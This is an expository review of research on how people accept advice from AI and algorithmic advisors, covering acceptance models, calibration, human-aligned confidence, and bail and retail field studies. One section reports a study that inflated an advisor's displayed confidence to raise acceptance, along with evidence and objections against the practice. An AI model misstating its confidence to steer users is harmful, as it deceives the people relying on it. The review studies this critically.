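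Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed the 2019 data and found algorithm appreciation in the first stage of their model. Both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised did not move further toward the advice when it did. This is another reason for an advisor not to exaggerate, since people who adopt an exaggerated estimate outright take on the whole error.

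People discount human advice too, so low acceptance of AI advice doesn't by itself show an aversion to AI. According to Yaniv, participants in an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical forecast. That is a w of about 0.33, slightly more than the 20–30% that Harvey and Fischer found for an advisor's advice, though the tasks differed. All these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, so developers can't safely assume either tendency and should measure how people respond to their own advisor.

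### Willingness and discrimination

On yes-or-no questions, people can fail to benefit from advice because they take too little of it or because they take the wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well people tell a signal from noise. Here right advice is the signal and wrong advice is the noise. As before, r and f are the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice that contradicts them. Then

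- discrimination: d′ = z(r) − z(f)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(r) + z(f)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means that they tend to accept it.

The average rates reported earlier, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People therefore weakly distinguished right from wrong advice and were clearly reluctant to take advice. In the earlier example, the radiologist is right on 80% of scans and the advisor on 90%, with independent errors.

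| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rates | 34% | 20% | 84.5% |
| Twice the discrimination, same bias | 42% | 15% | 86.4% |
| Same discrimination, no bias | 58% | 42% | 87.2% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

In this example, removing the radiologist's reluctance to accept advice helps more than doubling their ability to tell right advice from wrong. With a d′ of 0.43 and the best bias, the radiologist would accept 98% of right advice and 95% of wrong advice. Team accuracy would be 90.1%, barely better than if they accepted everything. If the radiologist and the advisor were equally accurate, a neutral bias would be best.

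For training, r is the weight of an error on a case the person would get wrong, and f is the weight of an error on a case they would get right. At the average rates, the first kind of error should count 1.7 times as much as the second. If the radiologist had the same discrimination but no bias, the ratio would be 1.4, so specialising in the cases people get wrong is more useful when they are reluctant to take advice. This assumes that the rates stay the same after retraining, but an advisor with different errors may be easier or harder to judge.

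The acceptance rates are rough. In some of the ten datasets, people judged the same cases again with the AI's help, up to several weeks later in one study, so some would have changed their answers even without advice. In four datasets, different people judged the cases with and without advice, so the researchers inferred acceptance by comparing the groups. They counted movement away from the advice as zero, which tends to raise the average.

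### An alternative that needs no acceptance model

*Beyond AI advice* also tests a procedure in which no one has to decide whether to accept a recommendation. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

The researchers simulated this procedure by combining recorded judgements people had made without help. Across the ten datasets, it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, and it was more accurate in every one, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for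 people who received advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The extra accuracy requires more work, since a second person had to judge 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The second person also has to be reasonably good at the task. On the fake hotel reviews, which people judged little better than chance, the procedure was 6.6 points more accurate than plain advice but 6.0 points less accurate than advice accompanied by a statement of the AI's accuracy. This suggests that adding the statement raised people's accuracy by nearly 13 points without any retraining.

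An AI for this procedure should also have its own training objective. Suppose people get a case right with probability s, independently of one another. The final answer is right with probability s + (1 − s)s if the AI is right, and s² if the AI is wrong. The difference, 2s(1 − s), is the weight the case should have in training. This weight is 0.5 for a case that half of people get right and 0.18 for one that 90% get right. Cases that nearly everyone gets wrong also have little weight, because the second person would probably reject the AI's correct answer. A developer can estimate these weights from records of unaided judgements, without any data on how people respond to advice.

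The comparison does not show how the procedure would fare against an advisor trained with a good acceptance model, because the AI systems in these datasets were not trained with one.

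## Fitting an acceptance model and adjusting the stated confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their two-stage model of advice-taking to thousands of recorded responses. They then used it to search for the way of displaying an advisor's confidence that would most help people who behave as the model predicts. Their method changes the stated confidence but not the recommendations.

### The data

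Online participants in the United States answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: identifying the art period of a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, judging whether an online comment was sarcastic, or guessing someone's income level from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale whose ends stood for the two answers and whose middle stood for complete uncertainty, so each response gave both an answer and a confidence. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer.

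The researchers produced the advice by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked without help, rather than using an AI. Averaging made the advice more confident on easy questions and roughly calibrated overall.

| Task | Participants | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
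| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Census | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

A response counts as changed if the pointer moved by more than a small amount. This definition is broader than acceptance because it includes people who already agreed with the advice and became more confident.

The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them whether a particular answer was right. The advice on paintings was actually right 90% of the time, but participants made poor use of it. On sarcasm and census data, they had much less to gain from following the advice more closely.

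### A model of the person in two stages

The first stage is a small neural network that predicts whether a person will change their response. Its 12 inputs include the advisor's confidence, whether the person and the advisor agree, and the person's initial confidence, age, education and opinion of AI. On people outside the training data, it reached an AUC above 0.81. Given one response that changed and one that did not, it therefore assigns the higher probability to the changed one more than 81% of the time.

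A second network, trained only on responses that people changed, predicts how far the person moves. It explained 73% of the variation on test data (R² = 0.73).

The first network predicts the most changes when the advice is confident and wrong. People are usually right, so wrong advice usually contradicts them, and many at least become less sure of their answer. Raising the displayed confidence for all advice will therefore also make the advisor's mistakes more persuasive.

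### Adjusting two numbers

The display works with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the recommended answer,

log odds of displayed confidence = slope × log odds of original confidence + offset

A slope of 1 and an offset of 0 leave the confidence unchanged. With a slope of 1 and an offset of 1, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. Neither the slope nor the offset can be negative, so the displayed confidence never falls below 50% and the recommendation never flips.

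To choose the two numbers, the researchers minimised the expected loss over the recorded cases:

(1 − c) × (loss of the initial response) + c × (loss of the predicted new response)

where c is the first network's predicted chance of a change. This has the same form as the team loss without effort costs, except that the person can move part of the way. The loss is log loss on the person's final confidence, so making people very sure of wrong answers is expensive.

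Both networks are differentiable, so the optimiser can compute how a small change in the offset affects the displayed confidence, then the predicted reaction, and finally the loss. Gradient descent adjusts only the slope and the offset, while the human model stays frozen. The finished display needs no personal data and is the same for everyone.

The method assumes that people would react to an altered confidence level as they reacted to the same level in the original data. But in that data, stated confidence was highest on easy questions. Someone who accepts advice given with 95% confidence on an easy painting may resist it on a hard one, and the model's inputs do not identify the question.

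The optimiser selected a large offset, so the stated confidence was fairly high even when the advisor was nearly undecided. In simulation, this raised final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79%, and 3.1 points at 85%.

### Tests with people

The researchers then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved more with the altered confidence on nearly all tasks, and the gains were larger on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. People who saw the altered confidence changed their responses 3.3 percentage points more often on average, compared with 9.1 points in the simulation.

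A further test used the same display with 50 people in the United Kingdom on each of two tasks. With the altered display, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on the painting task and 1.7 points higher on the city task. The gain in accuracy is statistically significant when both countries are pooled (p = 0.009), but the results for single tasks rest on about 25 people per display.

The fitted display may have worked mainly because people were too reluctant to take good advice. Another experiment, with 100 people on the painting task, supports this. One group saw the same very high confidence on every question, so the display gave no indication of which answers were doubtful. Their accuracy rose by 11.2 points after advice, compared with 12.8 points for the fitted display and 10.2 for the original. When Vodrahalli and colleagues adjusted for differences in people's initial responses, the constant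 and fitted displays did about equally well, and both did clearly better than the original. With so few people, the experiment can't show that fitting the curve helped more than displaying very high confidence on every question.

Some of the added confidence on paintings may also have been justified. The average strength of the advice was similar across the four tasks, but the advice was right much more often on paintings than on sarcasm, so the original display may have understated its reliability on paintings.

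### When a false confidence helps

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of a person who either keeps their initial response or adopts the displayed advice exactly, including its confidence. The person adopts the advice if its confidence exceeds their own, in some cases by a required margin. They assume the developer knows how often the person and the AI are each right. The table applies this theory to a radiologist, using invented figures and scoring by log loss, where lower is better.

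| Radiologist's confidence | Radiologist is right | Required margin | Advice is right | Loss, honest display | Altered display | Loss, altered display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10 points | 80% | 0.56 | 86% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 70% | none | 80% | 0.76 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 70% | 90% | none | 80% | 0.50 | 70% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 points | 62% | 0.67 | 71% | 0.68 |

Overstating the confidence helps in the first two rows, where the radiologist gives their own judgement too much weight and would ignore advice given with an accurate confidence. Understating it helps in the third row, where the radiologist is better than they think and would otherwise give up a good reading. In the last row, the advice is barely better than the radiologist's judgement. Exaggerating enough to get it accepted would leave the radiologist too confident, so it is best to state the true confidence.

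The right correction therefore depends on the person's confidence and on how reliable that confidence is. The fitted display uses neither, so it raises the advisor's stated confidence for both the overconfident radiologist and the underconfident one.

### The objection to misstating confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead people and write that the methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They present the work as evidence that developers should model the user, but argue that a sufficiently accurate model of behaviour could make such a display usable. Their participants got no feedback, so the tests could not measure how people react when they discover how often a confident advisor is wrong.

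Other experiments found that overstated confidence makes decisions worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities with an AI that was always 70% accurate but stated different levels of confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
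| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more right advice. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) also found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice from an overconfident AI than from one with appropriate confidence. Differences in the accuracy of the advice may explain much of the conflict with the earlier result, because accepting more advice helps more when the advice is right 90% of the time, as it was on paintings, than when it is right 70% of the time.

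Only 26% of the people who worked with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback on each answer during a practice phase. About 74% then recognised the overconfidence, but they lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more of its good advice. Their final results did not improve significantly. A developer who adjusted the stated confidence and disclosed it might therefore lose the benefit.

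In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested another deliberate distortion, based on prospect theory, which holds that people making risky choices treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, the display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%. In a rain-forecasting task with 150 people and a loan task with 175, decisions followed these adjusted predictions more closely than calibrated ones. Calibration alone made little difference, and stated trust was about the same. The researchers measured how strongly decisions correlated with predictions, but not whether the decisions were better.

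### What people learn from an altered display

People who see outcomes can learn to correct for an advisor's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and got feedback after every trial. Among people with an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first 10 of 50 trials to 87% in the last 10. People whose AI was not systematically overconfident or underconfident reached 86%.

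The researchers model how people interpret confidence with a slope and an offset on log odds, both of which change as people learn. The adjustment to the displayed confidence has the same form, so an experienced user could learn to reverse it and recover the original confidence. The adjustment would then have no effect on that user but would still mislead a new one.

Learning would probably be slower in practice, because the experiment made confidence an unusually good guide to whether the AI was right and participants had no useful judgement of their own to defend. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which people saw whether an AI was right and then reported how reliable they expected it to be. In 67.3% of trials the report did not change, though some people may have changed their minds by too little to report. A model of these beliefs,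 like a model of people's answers, may need one stage for whether they change and another for how much. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected, so an inflated confidence display might work for a while and then lose credibility after a surprising mistake.

The displayed confidence can also affect how people judge their own work. In the 2025 income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence drifted towards the AI's, so inflating the displayed confidence could make people more certain without making them more accurate.

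*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that an underconfident display can have the opposite effect. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged whether images showed a type of immature blood cell that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only its answers. When they later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before, with about a third less calibration error. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, so people learned from the cautious display to be less certain in general, but not which cells were difficult.

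The display that gets the best decisions today may therefore be a poor one for training doctors who must sometimes work alone. The researchers reject covertly misreporting confidence, even for teaching. They propose keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labeling any altered signal with its purpose.

### Aligning confidence with the person's own

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show how to make an AI's stated confidence more useful while keeping it truthful. They first show that ordinary calibration can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. The table below gives an invented example with 100 scans, and each cell shows how many scans really show a nodule.

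| | Advisor says 40% | Advisor says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist doubts a nodule | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Radiologist suspects a nodule | 9 of 20 (45%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All scans | 16 of 40 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The advisor is perfectly calibrated overall. But when the radiologist doubts that a nodule is present, higher confidence from the advisor means a nodule is less likely. Perhaps the advisor mistakes old scars for nodules and the radiologist recognises the scars.

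If a follow-up scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a nodule is above 25%, the best policy is to follow up every case except those where the radiologist has doubts and the advisor's confidence is 60%. A radiologist who treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act would never choose this policy, because it means acting on 40% and ignoring 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist, even when the person's own confidence rises with the true probability.

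The proposed remedy is human-alignment, which requires that the chance of a nodule never falls when the advisor's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. If this holds exactly, at least one optimal policy treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act. If it holds approximately, the possible loss is proportional to the size of the violations.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the advisor separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the advisor would display 35% or 20% when the radiologist doubts there is a nodule, and 45% or 80% when the radiologist suspects one. Each number matches the actual rate in the cases where it appears. This method requires recording the radiologist's confidence before showing the advice and having enough past cases at every confidence level. The displayed number already accounts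 for the radiologist's opinion, so a radiologist who lowers it because of their doubts would count those doubts twice.

The first evidence came from Vodrahalli and colleagues' data. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used AUC to measure how well confidence separated cases with one true answer from cases with the other. People with advice had a higher AUC than the advisor alone only on the cities task, where confidence was best aligned. The advisor alone was more accurate in all four tasks. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

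Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran that experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

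The groups also had different evidence, so this difference does not show what a developer would gain by changing the display. A fourth group allows a more direct test, because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's but the AI's confidence was recalibrated using data from 302 of the participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement is strong where their first guess was already the best one and weak elsewhere. The gain is small, but finer calibration might increase it.

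Alignment could also make an advisor easier to learn from. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) compare how much a learner loses relative to the best policy while learning when to act, with and without alignment. Without alignment, the learner may need to discover the right decision for every combination of human and AI confidence, which means 400 combinations if human confidence has 4 levels and AI confidence has 100. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for each level of human confidence, or 4 in this example, and the bound on the loss no longer depends on how many values the AI's confidence can take.

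Tests on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli and colleagues showed that a learner that assumes perfect alignment can do better than one that doesn't, even when alignment is imperfect. The learner in these tests is an algorithm that records every outcome, so the result shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but it doesn't show how quickly a radiologist would learn.

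## Estimating acceptance from records of past decisions

Most of the earlier experiments recorded what people thought before they saw any advice, but a hospital's records usually contain only the advisor's recommendation and the signed report. As the first section showed, a developer can't determine the acceptance probability p from these records without also knowing how often the radiologist would have reached the recommended answer anyway.

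### What agreement hides

Let q be the probability that the person would have chosen the recommended action without advice. If nobody moves away from the advice, then

observed agreement = q + (1 − q)p

p = (observed agreement − q) / (1 − q)

If a radiologist's reports match the advice on 80% of scans, p is 0.5 when q is 0.6, but only 0.2 when q is 0.75. When q is near 0.75, overestimating it by one percentage point lowers the estimate of p by about three points. Whatever q is, p can't be higher than the agreement rate.

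Field studies often report only the share of recommendations that people override. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun et al., 2022) reports that warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba departed from a packing algorithm's instructions on 5.8% of packages. If the workers would have packed 80% of the packages the same way without instructions, then they followed 71% of the instructions that differed from their own choice (p = 0.71). If that 80% were 90%, p would be 0.42.

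A car parts retailer used a tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants overrode its recommendations 71.24% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, so p is at most 0.29. If the merchants would have removed a tenth of the flagged products without prompting, p is about 0.21.

### Recording a judgement first, or hiding the advice at random

The direct solution is to record the person's initial judgement, and their confidence in it, before showing the advice, as Wolczynski and colleagues propose. This gives p for people who commit to a judgement first, but the X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that the estimate may be too low for people who see the advice from the start.

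A developer can instead hide the advice in randomly chosen cases. The advisor still produces a recommendation for those cases, so the rate at which people's decisions match the hidden recommendation estimates q. The match rate in the cases where people see the advice gives the remaining value in the formula.

Two trials in US courts used this design to test the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history, which comes with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the judge's decisions alongside the recommendations,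 and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a larger trial in four Utah counties. The values of p below come from applying the agreement formula to these figures.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Agreement, PSA hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement, PSA shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| p, all recommendations | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| p, when the PSA recommends release without cash bail | 0.23 | 0.10 |
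| p, when it recommends against such release | 0.15 | about 0 |

Treating the agreement rate as the acceptance rate would overestimate p at least fourfold in both places. Agreement was lower in Utah mainly because judges there made much harsher decisions than the PSA recommended. They also seem to have shifted their decisions towards its recommendations only when those were for release.

Counting decisions without comparing them with the recommendations can hide any response to the advice. In Dane County, the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group, and Imai and colleagues reported little overall effect on decisions. But agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points. The totals matched because changes towards leniency and strictness cancelled out.

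Estimating p by hiding the advice in some cases requires a lot of data. The Dane County figures are consistent with any p from about 0.06 to 0.31. If the judge had instead recorded an initial decision in each of the 948 cases with a visible PSA, about 285 of those decisions would have contradicted the PSA. Counting how many the judge then changed would have narrowed the range to about 0.14 to 0.23.

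### People who comply, ignore or defy

The formula assumes that nobody responds to advice by doing the opposite. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) examines this assumption using potential outcomes, which are the decisions a person would make in each case after each possible recommendation and after none. With two possible answers, there are four types of response.

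| Response type | Advisor recommends "clear" | No recommendation | Advisor recommends "nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | own judgement | own judgement | own judgement |
| Comply | "clear" | own judgement | "nodule" |
| Defy | "nodule" | own judgement | "clear" |
| Change | opposite of own judgement | own judgement | opposite of own judgement |

No one can observe the type directly, because only one of the three situations occurs in each case. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that a recommendation can only move a decision towards the recommended answer. This leaves two types, comply and ignore, and p is the share of compliers among cases where advice contradicts the person.

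Without monotonicity, the Dane County figures show only that p is between 0.19 and 1. For p to be 1, the judge would have had to accept the PSA's recommendation in every case where they initially disagreed with it, and reject it in about a third of the cases where they initially agreed. That is hard to believe, but the agreement rates do not rule it out. Under the modest assumption that the judge moved away from the PSA in at most 5% of the cases where they initially agreed, p is between 0.19 and 0.30.

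McLaughlin and Spiess also distinguish decisions made when an advisor gives no recommendation from decisions made without an advisor. A radiologist who knows that the advisor checks every scan may take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that the scan is clear. In that case, records from before the advisor was introduced give the wrong q for an advisor that sometimes gives no recommendation.

Imai and colleagues use potential outcomes to group arrestees by what they would do under each decision. For example, "preventable" arrestees would commit a new crime only if released, and "safe" arrestees would not commit one either way. These groups help show whether the judge responds to the PSA in the right cases. The Dane County data gave tentative evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

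### Overrides that reflect private information

People sometimes override advice because they know something the advisor doesn't, and acceptance then depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose an advisor contradicts a radiologist on 100 scans and is right on 60 of them. The radiologist, who has also read the patients' histories, accepts 70% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, so the acceptance rate p is 0.50. If a new advisor is right on 80 of its 100 contradictions, p rises to 0.60, although the radiologist judges advice the same way as before.

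McLaughlin and Spiess built this kind of knowledge into an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each decided which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. Participants saw only the role an applicant wanted, and the advisor saw only the applicant's personality type. While deciding, participants also knew that all engineers were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

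One advisor made the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type and was right about 76% of applicants. Another, designed for people who would ignore its advice on engineers and follow it on everyone else, was right about only 72%.

| | No advice | Most accurate advisor | Advisor designed for selective acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 69.5% | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Recommendations overridden | – | 19.7% | 25.6% |
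| Estimated q | – | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Estimated p | – | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The estimates of q come from the decisions of participants who received no advice. People overrode the more useful advisor more often, largely because it contradicted them more often. They also tended to override it when they should have, since they often rejected advice not to hire an engineer. A developer who treated a high override rate as a sign of a bad advisor would have chosen the less useful one.

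In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer that used a decision tool. For each product, the tool's decision was final in a random selection of stores, and merchants could override it in the rest. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history for them. An advisor for these merchants could therefore concentrate on mature and declining products, where the merchants' own judgement did worse.

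Other overrides reflect different priorities. Alibaba's algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. They may have chosen larger boxes to save effort. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied managers' responses to price recommendations. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the managers' choices were consistent with their noticing inventory and sales more readily than revenue, and the researchers tried two ways of making revenue more prominent. An estimate of p made before such a change may not be valid afterwards.

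Sun and colleagues used predicted overrides to change the advice. They identified orders that workers were likely to repack and adjusted the recommended box sizes, then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. The new algorithm reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%.

This is good evidence that predicting overrides can be useful, but it doesn't show that workers became more willing to accept advice. The new algorithm may have recommended the box they would have chosen anyway, which raises q and leaves p unchanged. The predictions may also have been too high. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the targeted orders as having more than a 50% chance of an override, yet workers using the old algorithm switched to a larger box in under 30% of them. Other kinds of override could explain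 part of the gap.

### Random advice as an instrument

Researchers can deal with private information by collecting it. In the Utah trial, judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. They used an open language model to turn the police officers' statements into numbers they could adjust for. This supports their assumption of unconfoundedness, that the records include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes gave the judge further information at the hearing, so Imai and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to missing information. A radiologist who talks to patients can also learn things that are missing from the records.

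If the advice varies at random, the developer can estimate the effect of a decision without knowing what the person knew. Economists call such a recommendation an instrument, because it changes the decision but affects the outcome only through that decision. Suppose a random half of similar patients get a recommendation for a follow-up scan and the other half do not. The recommendation raises the share who have the scan by 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%, and lowers the share with a missed cancer by 0.7 points, from 5% to 4.3%. The scan therefore prevented a missed cancer for 5% (0.7/14) of the patients whose scan depended on the recommendation.

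This calculation requires monotonicity because it attributes the whole difference to compliers. It also fails if the recommendation changes how carefully the radiologist carries out the scan. The result doesn't apply to patients who would get the same treatment with or without the recommendation, but the advisor can't help those patients anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best recommendation depends only on the effect among people whose decisions it changes.

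### Advice that the records do not contain

An advisor that never recommends a biopsy for patients under 40 leaves no record of how radiologists would respond if it did. Selective advisors such as TeamRules, the method of Wolczynski and colleagues, have the same problem. TeamRules gives advice only where the predicted probability of acceptance is at least 0.5. If the prediction is wrongly below 0.5 for some type of scan, it gives no advice on those scans and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. Showing advice in a small random share of those cases would provide that data.

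A related problem is that high stated confidence is linked to easy questions in the data of Vodrahalli and colleagues. A developer can separate their effects on acceptance by randomly varying the confidence expressed in the wording of advice on similar cases.

Score cut-offs sometimes provide similar variation by accident. Suppose an advisor flags only scans that score at least 0.5. Scans that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same, but only one gets a flag. If radiologists report a nodule on 20% of scans just below the cut-off and 36% of scans just above it, then for every 100 scans just above the cut-off, the flag changed 16 of the 80 reports that would otherwise have said "clear". The acceptance probability for flags near the cut-off is therefore 0.2.

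*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends this idea to algorithms with many inputs. For each case, its method calculates the share of very similar cases that receive the recommendation. If the share is strictly between 0 and 1, the records identify the recommendation's average effect on decisions, provided that people's responses do not jump at the boundary for some other reason. The paper also proves that the method cannot work throughout a region where all similar cases get the same recommendation.

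A cut-off can therefore be used to estimate p only for borderline cases, where acceptance may be unusually low because the advisor is unsure. If the radiologist sees the score, there may be no jump at the cut-off, since 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same.

When an algorithm always gives the same recommendation for one kind of case, a developer has to rely on stronger assumptions. Zhou's *Mind the Gap* (2023) studies recommendations to people who may not comply, and includes a case study on supervised release. People may still decide differently in cases where the recommendation is the same. If no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome (unconfoundedness), a developer can estimate the effects of the decisions from those differences. How people would respond to the missing recommendation remains uncertain, so the paper uses robust optimisation to choose a policy that performs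 well even under unfavourable assumptions.

### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

A developer can estimate p without knowing who was right. Estimating separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice requires the true answers, which records often include for only some decisions. If a hospital takes biopsies only when the radiologist reports a nodule, the records may not show for years that a warning the radiologist rejected was correct. The records then overstate how well the radiologist rejects wrong advice.

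The person may be misled too. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision-maker learns how good a machine is only after choosing to act. In this model, even a rational person can fail to discover the machine's true accuracy and may never stop occasionally overruling it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly hiding the advice can partly overcome this. They count a decision as wrong if it releases someone who then misses court, or requires cash bail from someone who would have appeared anyway. Nobody can observe how many people faced unnecessary bail, but random assignment makes the share of people who would appear if released about the same in both groups. If one group releases fewer of these people, more of them must have faced unnecessary bail.

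In the Dane County data, 23.1% of all arrestees were released without cash bail and missed court when the PSA was hidden, compared with 23.3% when the judge saw it. The share who were released and appeared fell from 51.6% to 51.1%, or by 0.6 points before rounding, so unnecessary bail must have risen by the same amount. Wrong decisions therefore rose by about 0.8 points, which chance could easily explain. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change.

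The researchers could not measure the PSA's accuracy by itself as precisely, because no arrestee's release depended on the PSA alone. They calculated bounds instead and found that the PSA tended to do worse than the judge, particularly by recommending unnecessary cash bail. A low probability of accepting the PSA's recommendations may therefore have kept decisions in Dane County from getting worse.

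In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reach a less favourable conclusion about overrides by other judges. Using a method they developed for bail records with missing outcomes, they found that 90% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. Accepting more recommendations would help those judges, but could harm decisions in a court like Dane County's.

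### Predicting individual acceptance, and keeping the prediction current

A single acceptance probability p for a whole hospital can fail to describe any of its radiologists. If half of them accept 10% of the advice that contradicts their own judgment and the other half accept 90%, the average is 50%. An advisor trained on this average would give the first group advice they mostly ignore, and the second group would follow its advice more often than the developer expects.

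People's confidence in their own judgement is the best-supported predictor of whether they will accept a recommendation. The experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues found that it predicts acceptance, as did studies by Wang and colleagues (2022) and Chong and colleagues (2022), which Wolczynski and colleagues cite. In later work, Wolczynski and colleagues make a separate prediction for each person, using that person's confidence and the advisor's.

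People also differ in how well they understand the advisor. In the hiring game, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice answered at least one question about their advisor incorrectly. The advantages of the better-designed advisors were clearer among participants who answered every question correctly, and mostly insignificant among the others.

Personal estimates need a lot of data. To estimate one radiologist's p to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 100 cases in which the advice contradicts the radiologist. If that happens on a fifth of scans, the developer needs about 500 scans. Separate estimates for four levels of confidence would take about 2,000. A reasonable compromise is to start from the average for all radiologists and move towards the personal figure as data accumulate.

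By then, the radiologist may have changed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that people who learn the correct answer after each case can become better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. Habits can also take time to form. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they began to do so only after two months. That study did not concern AI advice, but it suggests that a pilot lasting a few weeks could give a badly wrong estimate of how often people will override an advisor.

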